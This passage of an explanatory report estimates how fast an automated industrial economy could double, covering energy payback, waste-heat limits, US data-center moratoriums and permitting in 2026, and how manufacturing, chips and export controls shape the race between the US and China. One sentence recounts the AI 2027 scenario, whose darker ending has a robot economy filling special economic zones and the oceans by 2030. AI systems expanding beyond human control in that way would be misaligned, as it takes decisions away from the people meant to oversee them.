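Since growth can't exceed 1/τ, the fastest possible rate is about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to process the materials and build the factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

Binder assumes that most of these factories take two to three weeks to build, but even Tesla's Shanghai factory took almost six months. If every factory took six months, the same method would give a doubling time of about 33 days. Binder gets a similar figure, 32 days, by assuming factories have as much equipment as today's and ignoring delays. Combining such factories with six-month build times would slow growth further, but energy would probably still allow the economy to double within a few months.

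The design also depends on technology that nobody has used at this scale. The perovskite cells would have to last a year outdoors, and the battery's catalyst has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests. Supplying 100 terawatts, about five times the world's present energy use, would take more iodine and cesium than today's reserves contain. Seawater could provide the iodine, and Binder thinks designs without cesium should be possible. Manufacturers would also need to recycle these elements, because each panel would last only a year.

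In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman reaches a similar conclusion from figures on solar power. He notes that thin-film panels in sunny deserts already generate as much energy as it took to make them in about eight months, and that the price of solar panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. Another tenfold improvement could allow energy production to double in about a month. This is only an extrapolation, whereas Binder adds up the materials, but it is some evidence that a doubling time of weeks does not depend on one particular design.

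Neither estimate covers the whole economy. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to be much slower than energy, but vehicles, robots and computer chips might be, because they need much longer supply chains.

### How fast do living things multiply?

Forethought uses the growth of fruit fly and rat populations to estimate that the number of robots could double in days or weeks at the fastest. In ideal conditions, two flies can become about 200 in eight days, doubling roughly every 29 hours, while rats take about six weeks to double.

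A commenter objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time. A cheetah's top speed doesn't limit how fast a machine can go, and a superintelligent AI might design something that reproduces faster than a fly. The objection is logically right, because the speed at which animals reproduce doesn't rule out a faster one.

The comparison can also make fast reproduction look too easy. Laboratory flies eat food that other organisms have grown, whereas an industrial economy has to gather its own energy and refine its own materials. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better example because it can double in a couple of days using sunlight, though it doesn't have to make steel or send power to a distant city.

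Energy payback is probably a better guide to doubling times than flies or duckweed. Binder argues that even advanced nanotechnology would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and send it across a country, because it would need heavy batteries and wires. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days if the nanotechnology could do everything locally.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts, and the Earth's surface is about 510 trillion square meters, so the average is:

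$$\frac{20 \times 10^{12}}{5.1 \times 10^{14}} \approx 0.04 \text{ watts per square meter}$$

Human energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface, compared with the roughly 240 watts per square meter that the Earth absorbs from the sun. But a hundredfold increase, which would take fewer than seven doublings, would add about 4 watts per square meter, about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

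The table shows how much warmer the Earth would have to become to radiate the heat away, assuming the energy comes from sources such as fission or fusion.

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Heat in watts per square meter | Warming in °C, before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 100 times | 6.6 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 390 | 70 |

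For a hundredfold increase, feedbacks such as extra water vapor in the air would raise the warming to about 3°C.

Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculated in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that a civilization whose energy use grows about 1% a year could make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Growth of 1% a year for 1,000 years is about 14 doublings, which an economy that doubled every one to two years would complete in 14 to 28 years.

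Solar power generally adds less heat than fission or fusion because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. A panel that is darker than the ground beneath it still warms the planet, although *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe.

If a desert gets an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter, and the sand reflects 35% of it while a solar panel reflects 10%, the panel absorbs an extra 50 watts. Binder's panel would turn about 40 watts into electricity. A nuclear plant releases about 120 watts of heat to supply the same amount, including the heat from using the electricity, so solar power in a bright desert adds less than half as much heat. Over the ocean, which is darker than the panel, it might add none. Balbi and Lingam nevertheless reach their conclusion for solar energy as well as nuclear and fossil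 energy, so choosing solar would only delay the problem.

People could offset some of the heat by reflecting more sunlight into space. Canceling 4 watts per square meter would mean reflecting about another 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and canceling 40 would take about 12%. Greater efficiency would help only to a limited extent, at least for basic materials, because the best iron and aluminum plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy.

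### Limits on speed and limits on size

A long payback time slows every doubling, but a shortage of land has little effect until almost none is left. The table shows roughly how large the economy could grow before reaching each limit on its size, if it used resources as it does now.

| Limit | Size compared with today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable oil | 4 times | 2 |
| Copper resources | 8 times | 3 |
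| Natural gas | 8–10 times | 3 |
| Heat from fission or fusion, equal to doubling carbon dioxide | 100 times | 7 |
| Binder's solar panels on all land | 300 times | 8 |

Limits on speed would come first, slowing even the first doubling, when the economy is still far from running out of any major resource. Shortages of oil, copper and gas would come next, but all three have substitutes. The limits on heat and land are much harder to get around. The economy would reach the heat limit about 10 to 16 years after full automation if the first doubling took four to five years, later ones took one to two years each and energy use grew in line with output.

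Solar panels on the ocean would raise the last figure in the table, since most sunlight falls there. 80,000 Hours quotes Shulman as suggesting that people might eventually capture 5–10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, or 500 to 1,000 times present energy use. That is well below the 3,000-fold increase that Forethought used to estimate how many chips the Earth could power. Using only land would reduce that estimate tenfold, from five orders of magnitude to four.

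Growth beyond that would have to happen mostly in space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. Computing would be one of the easier industries to move because its products are information. But heat can leave only by radiation in a vacuum, so Zhu and Zhu expect large orbital data centers to need radiators covering several square kilometers.

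## How much could permits, land disputes and politics delay construction?

Politics has delayed only a small share of planned data centers so far, because few of the bans apply to projects that are about to go ahead. But US opposition grew very quickly in 2026 and is reaching states that used to compete for data centers. AI can speed up slow paperwork but can't make voters agree, so refusals by a few large states or Congress would matter much more.

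### The backlash of 2026

A US data center usually needs permission from its city or county. Local governments can refuse to rezone the land, ban large data centers, or declare a moratorium, which temporarily stops approvals. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that counted 28 local measures by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later.

That figure includes new regulations as well as pauses, and other counts vary widely. The Bipartisan Policy Center found 54 local moratoriums in July, according to S&P Global. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) lists 632 places, found by searching local meeting records. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026), which explains its method more fully, counted 222 moratoriums and proposals in April, with 148 in force, but some of them cover solar, wind and battery projects. Most moratoriums last 6 to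 12 months.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects worth about $130 billion in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The report doesn't separate the two. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that Relae, which counts only cancellations, found 16 in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments refused seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae estimates the lost investment at $64 billion.

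Residents object to noise, water use and especially higher electricity bills. When a utility builds power lines and plants for a data center, it often recovers the cost from all its customers over decades. If the data center then uses less power than expected, other customers may have to pay for unneeded equipment. But a large customer can also lower other customers' bills by sharing the cost of existing equipment. Newsweek (2026) reported that electricity costs had risen 15% in Utah and 14% in Illinois by June, but those figures don't show how much data centers contributed.

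Developers could easily afford to pay for the grid themselves, since electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. They could also pay the neighbors. One percent of the yearly price of a gigawatt of computing is at least $100 million, or $10,000 per resident in a town of 10,000. Such payments might win over some towns, but probably not people who object to AI itself.

### New York and the midterms

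In July New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more until officials finish reviewing their effects. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the order doesn't affect local permits or applications that the agency had already judged complete. In May, data centers asking for nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order sets no deadline.

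New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June, and some of its rules apply to data centers as small as one megawatt. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul in early December. Maine's legislature also approved a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it.

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favored them. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Towns that hold such votes are probably more hostile to data centers than average, but opposition is common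 elsewhere too. In a poll cited in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026), 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban.

Data centers also came up in statewide races. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) reports that the next governors of Georgia and Maine want to pause construction, and that the next governor of Texas called for a moratorium during the campaign. Democrats won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities for the first time since 1996. Groups linked to the AI industry spent millions of dollars with little success. But Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that voters were also worried about prices and corruption.

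### How much capacity has it delayed?

The backlash has less effect on construction than the dollar totals suggest. SemiAnalysis checked the moratoriums against individual projects and found that they would probably delay only three, as Tom's Hardware reports in *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Those three account for about 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in places with moratoriums, an amount equal to 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027. Most of the other bans didn't cover the project's site or the permit it needed, or weren't in force at the right time to delay it.

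The audit came out before the election and omits a pause by the environmental regulator in Texas. It also covers moratoriums but not refusals of individual projects, so Relae's cancellations could add to the total. If the $64 billion covers buildings and power equipment but not chips, and these cost roughly $12 billion a gigawatt, the canceled projects come to about 5 gigawatts. Some might have failed anyway, and others may reappear elsewhere.

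City councils in Arizona have unanimously rejected large projects (Perkins Coie, 2026). One was Project Blue, which Tucson refused to annex in August 2025. Its developer switched to a design that needs less water and went ahead with the project outside the city limits.

A much wider pause would still delay AI companies by months rather than years. Suppose states postponed a third of one year's new capacity. If new capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, like sales of AI computing power, it would reach the level expected for that year about five months late (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44 years). Repeated or permanent pauses would cause longer delays.

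### Which approvals does each project need?

A company that builds on private land with its own money may need few federal approvals. Local governments, state agencies and the utility make most of the decisions. The times below are rough and vary a lot from place to place.

| Project | Main US approvals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | Local zoning, air permit for generators, grid connection | 6–18 months, plus any longer wait for the grid |
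| Fab | Local zoning, air and wastewater permits, often a wetlands permit | 1–3 years |
| Gas power plant | Air permit, state siting approval, grid and pipeline connections | 1–3 years, plus any longer wait for the grid |
| Long power line | Route approval in each state, rights to cross private land, review of any federal land | 5–10 years or more |

The grid connection is often the slowest step for a data center. The chief executive of the utility NextEra said it takes five to seven years in some areas, according to S&P Global. Long power lines are slow to build because one state or landowner can hold up the entire route. Developers proposed the SunZia line from New Mexico to Arizona in 2006 and started building it in 2023.

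A developer can apply for zoning, air permits and a grid connection at the same time, so the total wait is closer to the longest of the three than to their sum. But agencies need a fairly complete design before they can judge a project's pollution, and lenders may hold back until the zoning is certain. Lawsuits usually come after an approval. In August 2025, 20 months after a Virginia county approved rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a huge data center complex, a judge threw out the rezoning because the county had not announced its hearing properly.

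Some companies build first and get permits later. xAI ran gas turbines at its first Memphis data center for about a year, arguing that they were temporary, before the county issued a permit for 15 of them.

### Have reforms helped?

Federal subsidies can trigger a federal environmental review, which threatened to delay the subsidized fabs. A law signed in October 2024 exempted many of them, including those under construction by the end of that year. The law probably saved little time, because TSMC, Intel and Samsung had all broken ground before receiving their grants. It also left state rules in place. Micron announced a giant memory complex near Syracuse, New York, in October 2022, but broke ground only in January 2026, after a long environmental review.

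In July 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers, and the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for them. Building on federal land can avoid county zoning disputes, though the power lines may still have to cross other people's property. The largest AI data centers now running are on private land, so these measures have not yet made much visible difference.

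Letting builders start sooner may be a more useful change. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency said that, before the air permit arrives, they could begin work on parts of a site that emit no pollution. The company can then put up the building while it waits, but it loses money if the permit never comes.

### Taiwan, Japan, China and the Gulf

Many of Taiwan's fabs are in science parks, where the government assembles the land and arranges water and power before a company moves in. Even so, TSMC dropped plans for a site in the Longtan science park in 2023 after local landowners protested. In 2024, Taiwan also stopped approving data centers above 5 megawatts in the north of the island because power was short.

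TSMC and its partners broke ground on a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, in April 2022, about six months after announcing it. Micron's New York project took more than three years to reach the same point. Market conditions may explain part of the difference, but the Japanese government also strongly supported the Kumamoto fab and helped pay for it.

China's government owns the urban land and the main grid companies, so it can approve a factory together with its power plant and transmission line. In 2024 the country added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, several times as much as the US. Residents have few ways to block a project that the central government wants, and they can't protect a company from a ban.

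The Gulf states have state-owned land and energy and a lot of money, and can approve a project almost as soon as the ruler agrees. But they still need foreign governments to approve chip exports. Abu Dhabi announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in May 2025, but the US did not authorize a large shipment of advanced Nvidia chips to the campus's main developer until November.

### What could AI speed up?

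AI can already draft much of an application and could prepare the environmental studies, apart from field surveys that must be done in particular seasons. It could also compare thousands of public comments with the design. It could check that a county had met every legal requirement, which might have prevented the mistake in Virginia. Agencies could use similar tools to review applications, if the law allowed it and they trusted the results.

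Suppose an approval takes 24 months, with six for preparing the application, six for official review, and twelve for hearings, appeals and lawsuits. If AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, the total falls to 13.2 months. Speeding them up further would save at most another 1.2 months. The last stage is harder to shorten because people need time to read a proposal, attend a hearing and vote. AI could perhaps help judges decide cases sooner, but opponents could use it to find more flaws and file more objections.

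A wait for permits also slows growth less than an equally long construction period would, because an application ties up hardly any steel or machines. If permits take two years and the economy doubles every year, companies can keep pace by applying now for four times as many sites as they are opening. A cap on the number of approvals would slow growth much more. If officials approved only 100 new sites a year, growth would stop compounding, however quickly they approved each one.

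### Special economic zones

Governments could get around this limit by approving a whole area once. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines that the US and China create special economic zones in 2028 so that AIs and robots can build factories without the usual red tape. In the scenario's darker ending, the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

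The most successful special economic zone is Shenzhen, which China opened to foreign investment and market prices in 1980. According to official figures, its economy grew about 21% a year for nearly four decades, doubling every 3.7 years. That is a little faster than the first doubling in Binder's model of an automated economy. But Shenzhen also drew millions of workers from the rest of China and a lot of capital from nearby Hong Kong, so lighter rules can explain only part of its growth.

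Most zones do far worse. A 2017 World Bank study of several hundred zones found that they generally grew no faster than the countries they were in. Governments can also reverse the rules, as Honduras did in 2022 when it repealed the law behind its largely self-governing zones after investors had started building. A zone for robots would need reliable power, ports and suppliers as well as permissive rules, and investors would need to believe that the rules would last.

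### Can politics do more than delay?

Binder accepts that regulation will slow automation but thinks it would be very hard to stop automation altogether. If one US state bans the robots, builders can move to another, and if the US gives them up, China can still build a much larger industrial base. Even if the US and China agreed to a ban, they would have to stop every other country too, and Binder expects the profits to be so large that someone would always be tempted to build. Forethought summarizes Binder's main result as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That may be right if regulation only adds costs and delays, but a growth model can't predict how often governments will refuse to allow construction at all.

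Bitcoin mining moved to other countries after China banned it in 2021. China had hosted about half of the industry, and the computing power used for mining worldwide fell by about half within weeks. It recovered by the end of the year as miners set up in the US, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. A fab would be much harder to move than mining machines, which can be packed into shipping containers.

The history of nuclear power supports the opposite view. After 1978, US utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades, and several European countries abandoned the technology. Protests and stricter safety rules contributed, along with high costs and weak demand. Much of the rich world turned away from nuclear power, although China later built dozens of reactors. Nuclear power never offered profits on the scale Binder describes, though, so governments had less reason to allow it.

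Refusals to allow AI data centers could spread too. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) finds that some governments now restrict data centers before anyone has proposed one. Lansing expects the next Congress to debate a national moratorium. If Texas and Georgia adopt long pauses, developers will lose two of the obvious alternatives to states that turn them down. Companies can avoid the grid by generating their own power, but they still need land, gas and air permits.

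Competition between countries may push governments to speed up construction. Davidson and MacAskill suggest in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, which would give democracies a reason to relax their own rules. A government could also restrict data centers near homes while allowing robot factories in remote areas.

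The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Binder for data centers within the US, since hundreds of local measures have had little effect on construction. It is less informative about an industry with only a few suppliers. The Dutch government can decide who receives ASML's EUV machines, and it has kept them out of China for years. A small group of governments could therefore hold back leading-edge chips far more effectively than thousands of towns could hold back data centers, as long as those governments continued to agree and no one else learned to make the machines.

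## Which countries would manufacturing capacity favor?

A fast takeoff driven mostly by software would favor the US, which has most of the world's AI chips and leading AI companies. The more a takeoff depends on factories and robots, the more it would favor China, which installs more industrial robots than all other countries combined but lacks the best chips. A lead of a year or two in AI could eventually outweigh China's larger industrial base, but probably not during the first several years of an industrial explosion.

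### Who controls each loop

Forethought argues that each feedback loop gives power to whoever owns its inputs. The software loop needs only algorithms and existing chips, so one country, or even one company, could pull far ahead. That country would probably be the US.

The chip-technology loop would spread power more widely. The US would still need Taiwan to manufacture the chips, South Korea to make most of the memory, and Japan and the Netherlands to supply materials and machines. Any of them could slow the loop by refusing to cooperate.

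Producing chips and robots also requires mines, power plants and construction. Forethought expects this to favor countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, because they combine a strong industrial base with permissive rules.

That description fits China better than the Gulf states, which have money, energy and fast permits but much less industry. Saudi Arabia accounts for about 1% of world manufacturing, so its output would have to double almost five times to match China's today. It could import machines to grow faster, but would then depend on the countries that make them.

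Full automation would also help the Gulf states because having a small population would matter less. Binder points out that a country with few people but many automated factories could have far more military power than a populous country without them. China's huge workforce would become less of an advantage.

### Where the capacity is now

The table shows rough shares of world production or capacity, except for robots, where it shows shares of new installations in 2025.

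| | China | US | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, by value | 28% | 17% | Japan and Germany, about 5% each |
| Industrial robots installed | 59% | 6% | Japan 6%, Germany 4% |
| Magnets for robot motors | 90% | 3% | Japan 3% |
| Precision bearings for robots | 40% | Under 15% | Japan 25%, Germany 20% |
| Leading-edge chips | Very little | Small | Taiwan, most of the total |

The figures for magnets and bearings come from McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*, which attributes much of China's strength in humanoid parts to its electric car industry. In April 2025, China used its position in magnets by requiring export licenses for some magnets and rare earths. Within weeks, several foreign car factories had to pause production. A robot maker that lost its supply of magnets would face the same problem.

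Factories worldwide installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, including 354,000 in China (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). The US installed about 38,500 (李, 2026, *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场*). Both articles use data from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group. About 2 million industrial robots were already working in Chinese factories, roughly 40% of the world total, according to the group's May 2026 article *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*.

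China still has fewer robots per worker than several other countries. The Robot Report gives figures of 166 for China, 446 for Japan, 449 for Germany and 1,220 for South Korea (the usual measure is robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers). Foreign brands also supplied 45% of the robots China installed in 2025, so losing access to them would hurt. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports an industry forecast that installations in China will grow only 5–10% a year through 2029, a rate at which they would double every 7 to 14 years.

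China also has a large advantage in electricity. It added 430 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with about 50 in the US. Much of China's new capacity was solar, which doesn't generate power around the clock, so growth in electricity use is a fairer measure. China's use has been rising by roughly 500 terawatt-hours a year, equal to almost 60 gigawatts running constantly. That is about three times the data center capacity that Patel expected the US to add in 2026.

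The US leads in computing power. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the US hosted about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer capacity in its dataset and China hosted 15%.

### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose two countries grow at the same rate, but one starts *h* years earlier. If output doubles every *d* years, the ratio of the leader's output to its rival's is:

$$\frac{Y_L}{Y_R} = \frac{B_L}{B_R} \times 2^{h/d}$$

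*B* is the size of each country's industry before rapid growth begins. If industry doubles every year, a two-year lead multiplies the leader's output relative to its rival's by four. If the rival starts with three times as much industry, that offsets about 1.6 years of the lead (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6), and the leader ends up only a third larger.

The next table converts China's present advantages over the US into years of yearly doubling.

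| Measure | China compared with the US | Equivalent head start in years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, by value | 1.6 times | 0.7 |
| Electricity generation | 2.3 times | 1.2 |
| Industrial robots installed per year | 9 times | 3.2 |
| Steel production | 12 times | 3.6 |

The physical measures are probably more relevant to an industrial explosion, because a fast-growing economy would need a lot of steel, machinery and power. Manufacturing output measured by value includes products like medicines, which contribute little to building factories. But steel production exaggerates China's advantage, because much of the steel has gone into apartment buildings, and the US could import steel or build more mills.

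Even small differences in growth rates can outweigh a head start. Suppose the leader starts two years before its rival and doubles every 12 months. The table shows how many years the rival needs, from its own start, to catch up.

| Rival's doubling time | Same initial size | Three times the leader's initial size |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Never | Never |
| 11 months | 22 | 4.6 |
| 10 months | 10 | 2.1 |
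| 9 months | 6 | 1.2 |

A rival could cut two months from each doubling by approving factories faster or consuming less of its output. Better AI could give the leader a similar advantage. If the smaller country doubled its manufacturing capacity every 10 months and the larger one every 12, the smaller would overcome a threefold disadvantage in eight years without a head start.

These examples assume that yearly doubling begins at once, but in Binder's model the first doubling takes about 4.3 years and the second takes 1.9. The leader would grow only about 40% over the first two years. If each later doubling took a year, a leader with a two-year head start would need more than seven years to overtake a rival three times its size. During that time, the rival might copy the leader's AI, impose an embargo or start a war.

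### Could a country lose in AI and win in industry?

In a January 2026 conversation published by Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill considered whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI, meaning AI that can do the work people do, but still win the race to industrial dominance. China could do this only if its AI became good enough to run factories before the US had built up a much larger industrial base. If Chinese AI reached that level a year after American AI, and industrial capacity doubled every year, the delay would set China back by at most a factor of two, which is less than its present lead in robots or steel.

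The conversation also covered why having twice a rival's GDP could mean being 30 years ahead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure seems to come from how long economies have recently taken to double, about 30 years. The inference makes sense if the larger economy grew through better technology. In Binder's model, however, a country doubles its output by building more of the same factories, so it would have twice as many weapons but no better ones.

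Other writers expect AI itself to decide the outcome. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. If so, the US could win before China had time to use its factories. His argument is most convincing for cyberattacks, which need little new hardware. A new kind of missile or drone would still have to be tested and produced. Forethought notes that a lack of physical infrastructure for experiments could hold back some technologies until industry expands.

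In the podcast episode listed as Metacast's *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that the US and China have very different goals for AI. He counts energy and deployment among China's advantages and chips among its limitations.

### What export controls can do

Since October 2022, the US has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The equipment controls are harder to evade because lithography machines are much harder to smuggle than chips. Without ASML's EUV machines, Chinese fabs will probably stay behind until China can make enough of its own, perhaps in the 2030s.

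Controls on chips depend more on politics. In December 2025 the US president announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, to approved customers in China. The US can also restrict AI models. Binder reports that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government temporarily put export controls on the model because it was worried about AI's hacking abilities.

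A shortage of chips could limit how many robots China can run. If a server with eight AI chips can do the work of 130 people, as Binder assumes, replacing 100 million factory workers would take about 6 million chips. If Chinese companies could make 2 million equivalent chips a year for this purpose, they would need about three years, or about 30 if the work took ten times as much computing power. So the value of chip export controls depends heavily on how much computing power a robot needs.

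Controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry. SEMI forecast that China would spend $38 billion on fab equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the US, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. Although its machines are worse, China is spending more than any one of the four.

### Do new fabs come too late?

One critic of US chip policy argues that new chip plants matter little to the AI race whether takeoff is fast or slow. In a fast takeoff, the important chips would come from plants that already exist or are nearly finished. In a slow one, AI would spread around the world, and the countries that used it most would benefit most, wherever the chips were made.

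The first half of this argument holds if takeoff ends by about 2030. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. A fab that started construction now would reach full output between 2029 and 2031. But if AI progress depends on hardware feedback loops that take a decade, today's decisions about fabs could matter a lot.

The second half of the argument depends on chips ending up wherever they are most valuable, much as sanctioned Russian oil still sells. But oil has many producers, whereas TSMC makes nearly all the best chips with machines from a single supplier. A country with ten times its rival's computing power could also run ten times as many AIs, even if their software were equally good. In response to objections like these, the critic conceded that export controls probably matter.

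Export controls on finished chips can affect a country's AI sooner than a new fab can. Export control researchers suggest that chip controls could affect Chinese AI within about two years, whereas controls on chipmaking equipment take about five, because fabs can keep using the machines they already have. Even controls on finished chips would have little effect if takeoff were over within a year.

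### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leading country could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Its argument depends on growth that keeps accelerating. If one country's GDP is 50% larger than another's and both grow 3% a year, the larger country is 14 years ahead. Forethought calculates in a footnote that if both later follow the same accelerating path, 14 years apart, until their output doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

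Trade makes this much harder. The US produces about a quarter of world GDP, and if the other countries traded freely with each other, they could outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world GDP. The US and its allies already have that much. Forethought also thinks the US or China could reach that share alone by leading in AI, since Britain's share of world GDP rose eightfold during the industrial revolution.

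No country makes everything it needs, so ending trade with the rest of the world would be expensive. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 1.6 years, and a government seeking dominance might accept that delay. It could instead reduce its trade gradually.

The harder problem is stopping other countries from copying the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would make a lot of money by selling advice to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany. Those manufacturers would then build robots in Germany, and the robots could build more robots there. Forethought concludes that the leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks this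 would most likely happen if the US and its allies extended today's chip controls.

The alliance would have to hold together for years, even though its members could profit from selling to the countries it excluded. Forethought suggests that a shared commitment to democracy might help. A reader replied that some of the Trump administration's statements and actions make it harder to contrast the US with authoritarian countries. If South Korea, Japan or the Netherlands stopped trusting the US, controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would weaken quickly.

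In a November 2026 podcast, Forethought discussed whether a US lead in space could later make up for China pulling ahead on Earth. SpaceX could give the US about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and the US might use that capacity to keep rivals out of space. But industry could grow roughly a hundredfold on Earth before waste heat became a serious limit. By then, a country that dominated manufacturing could probably build plenty of its own rockets, though the US might stop it from launching them.
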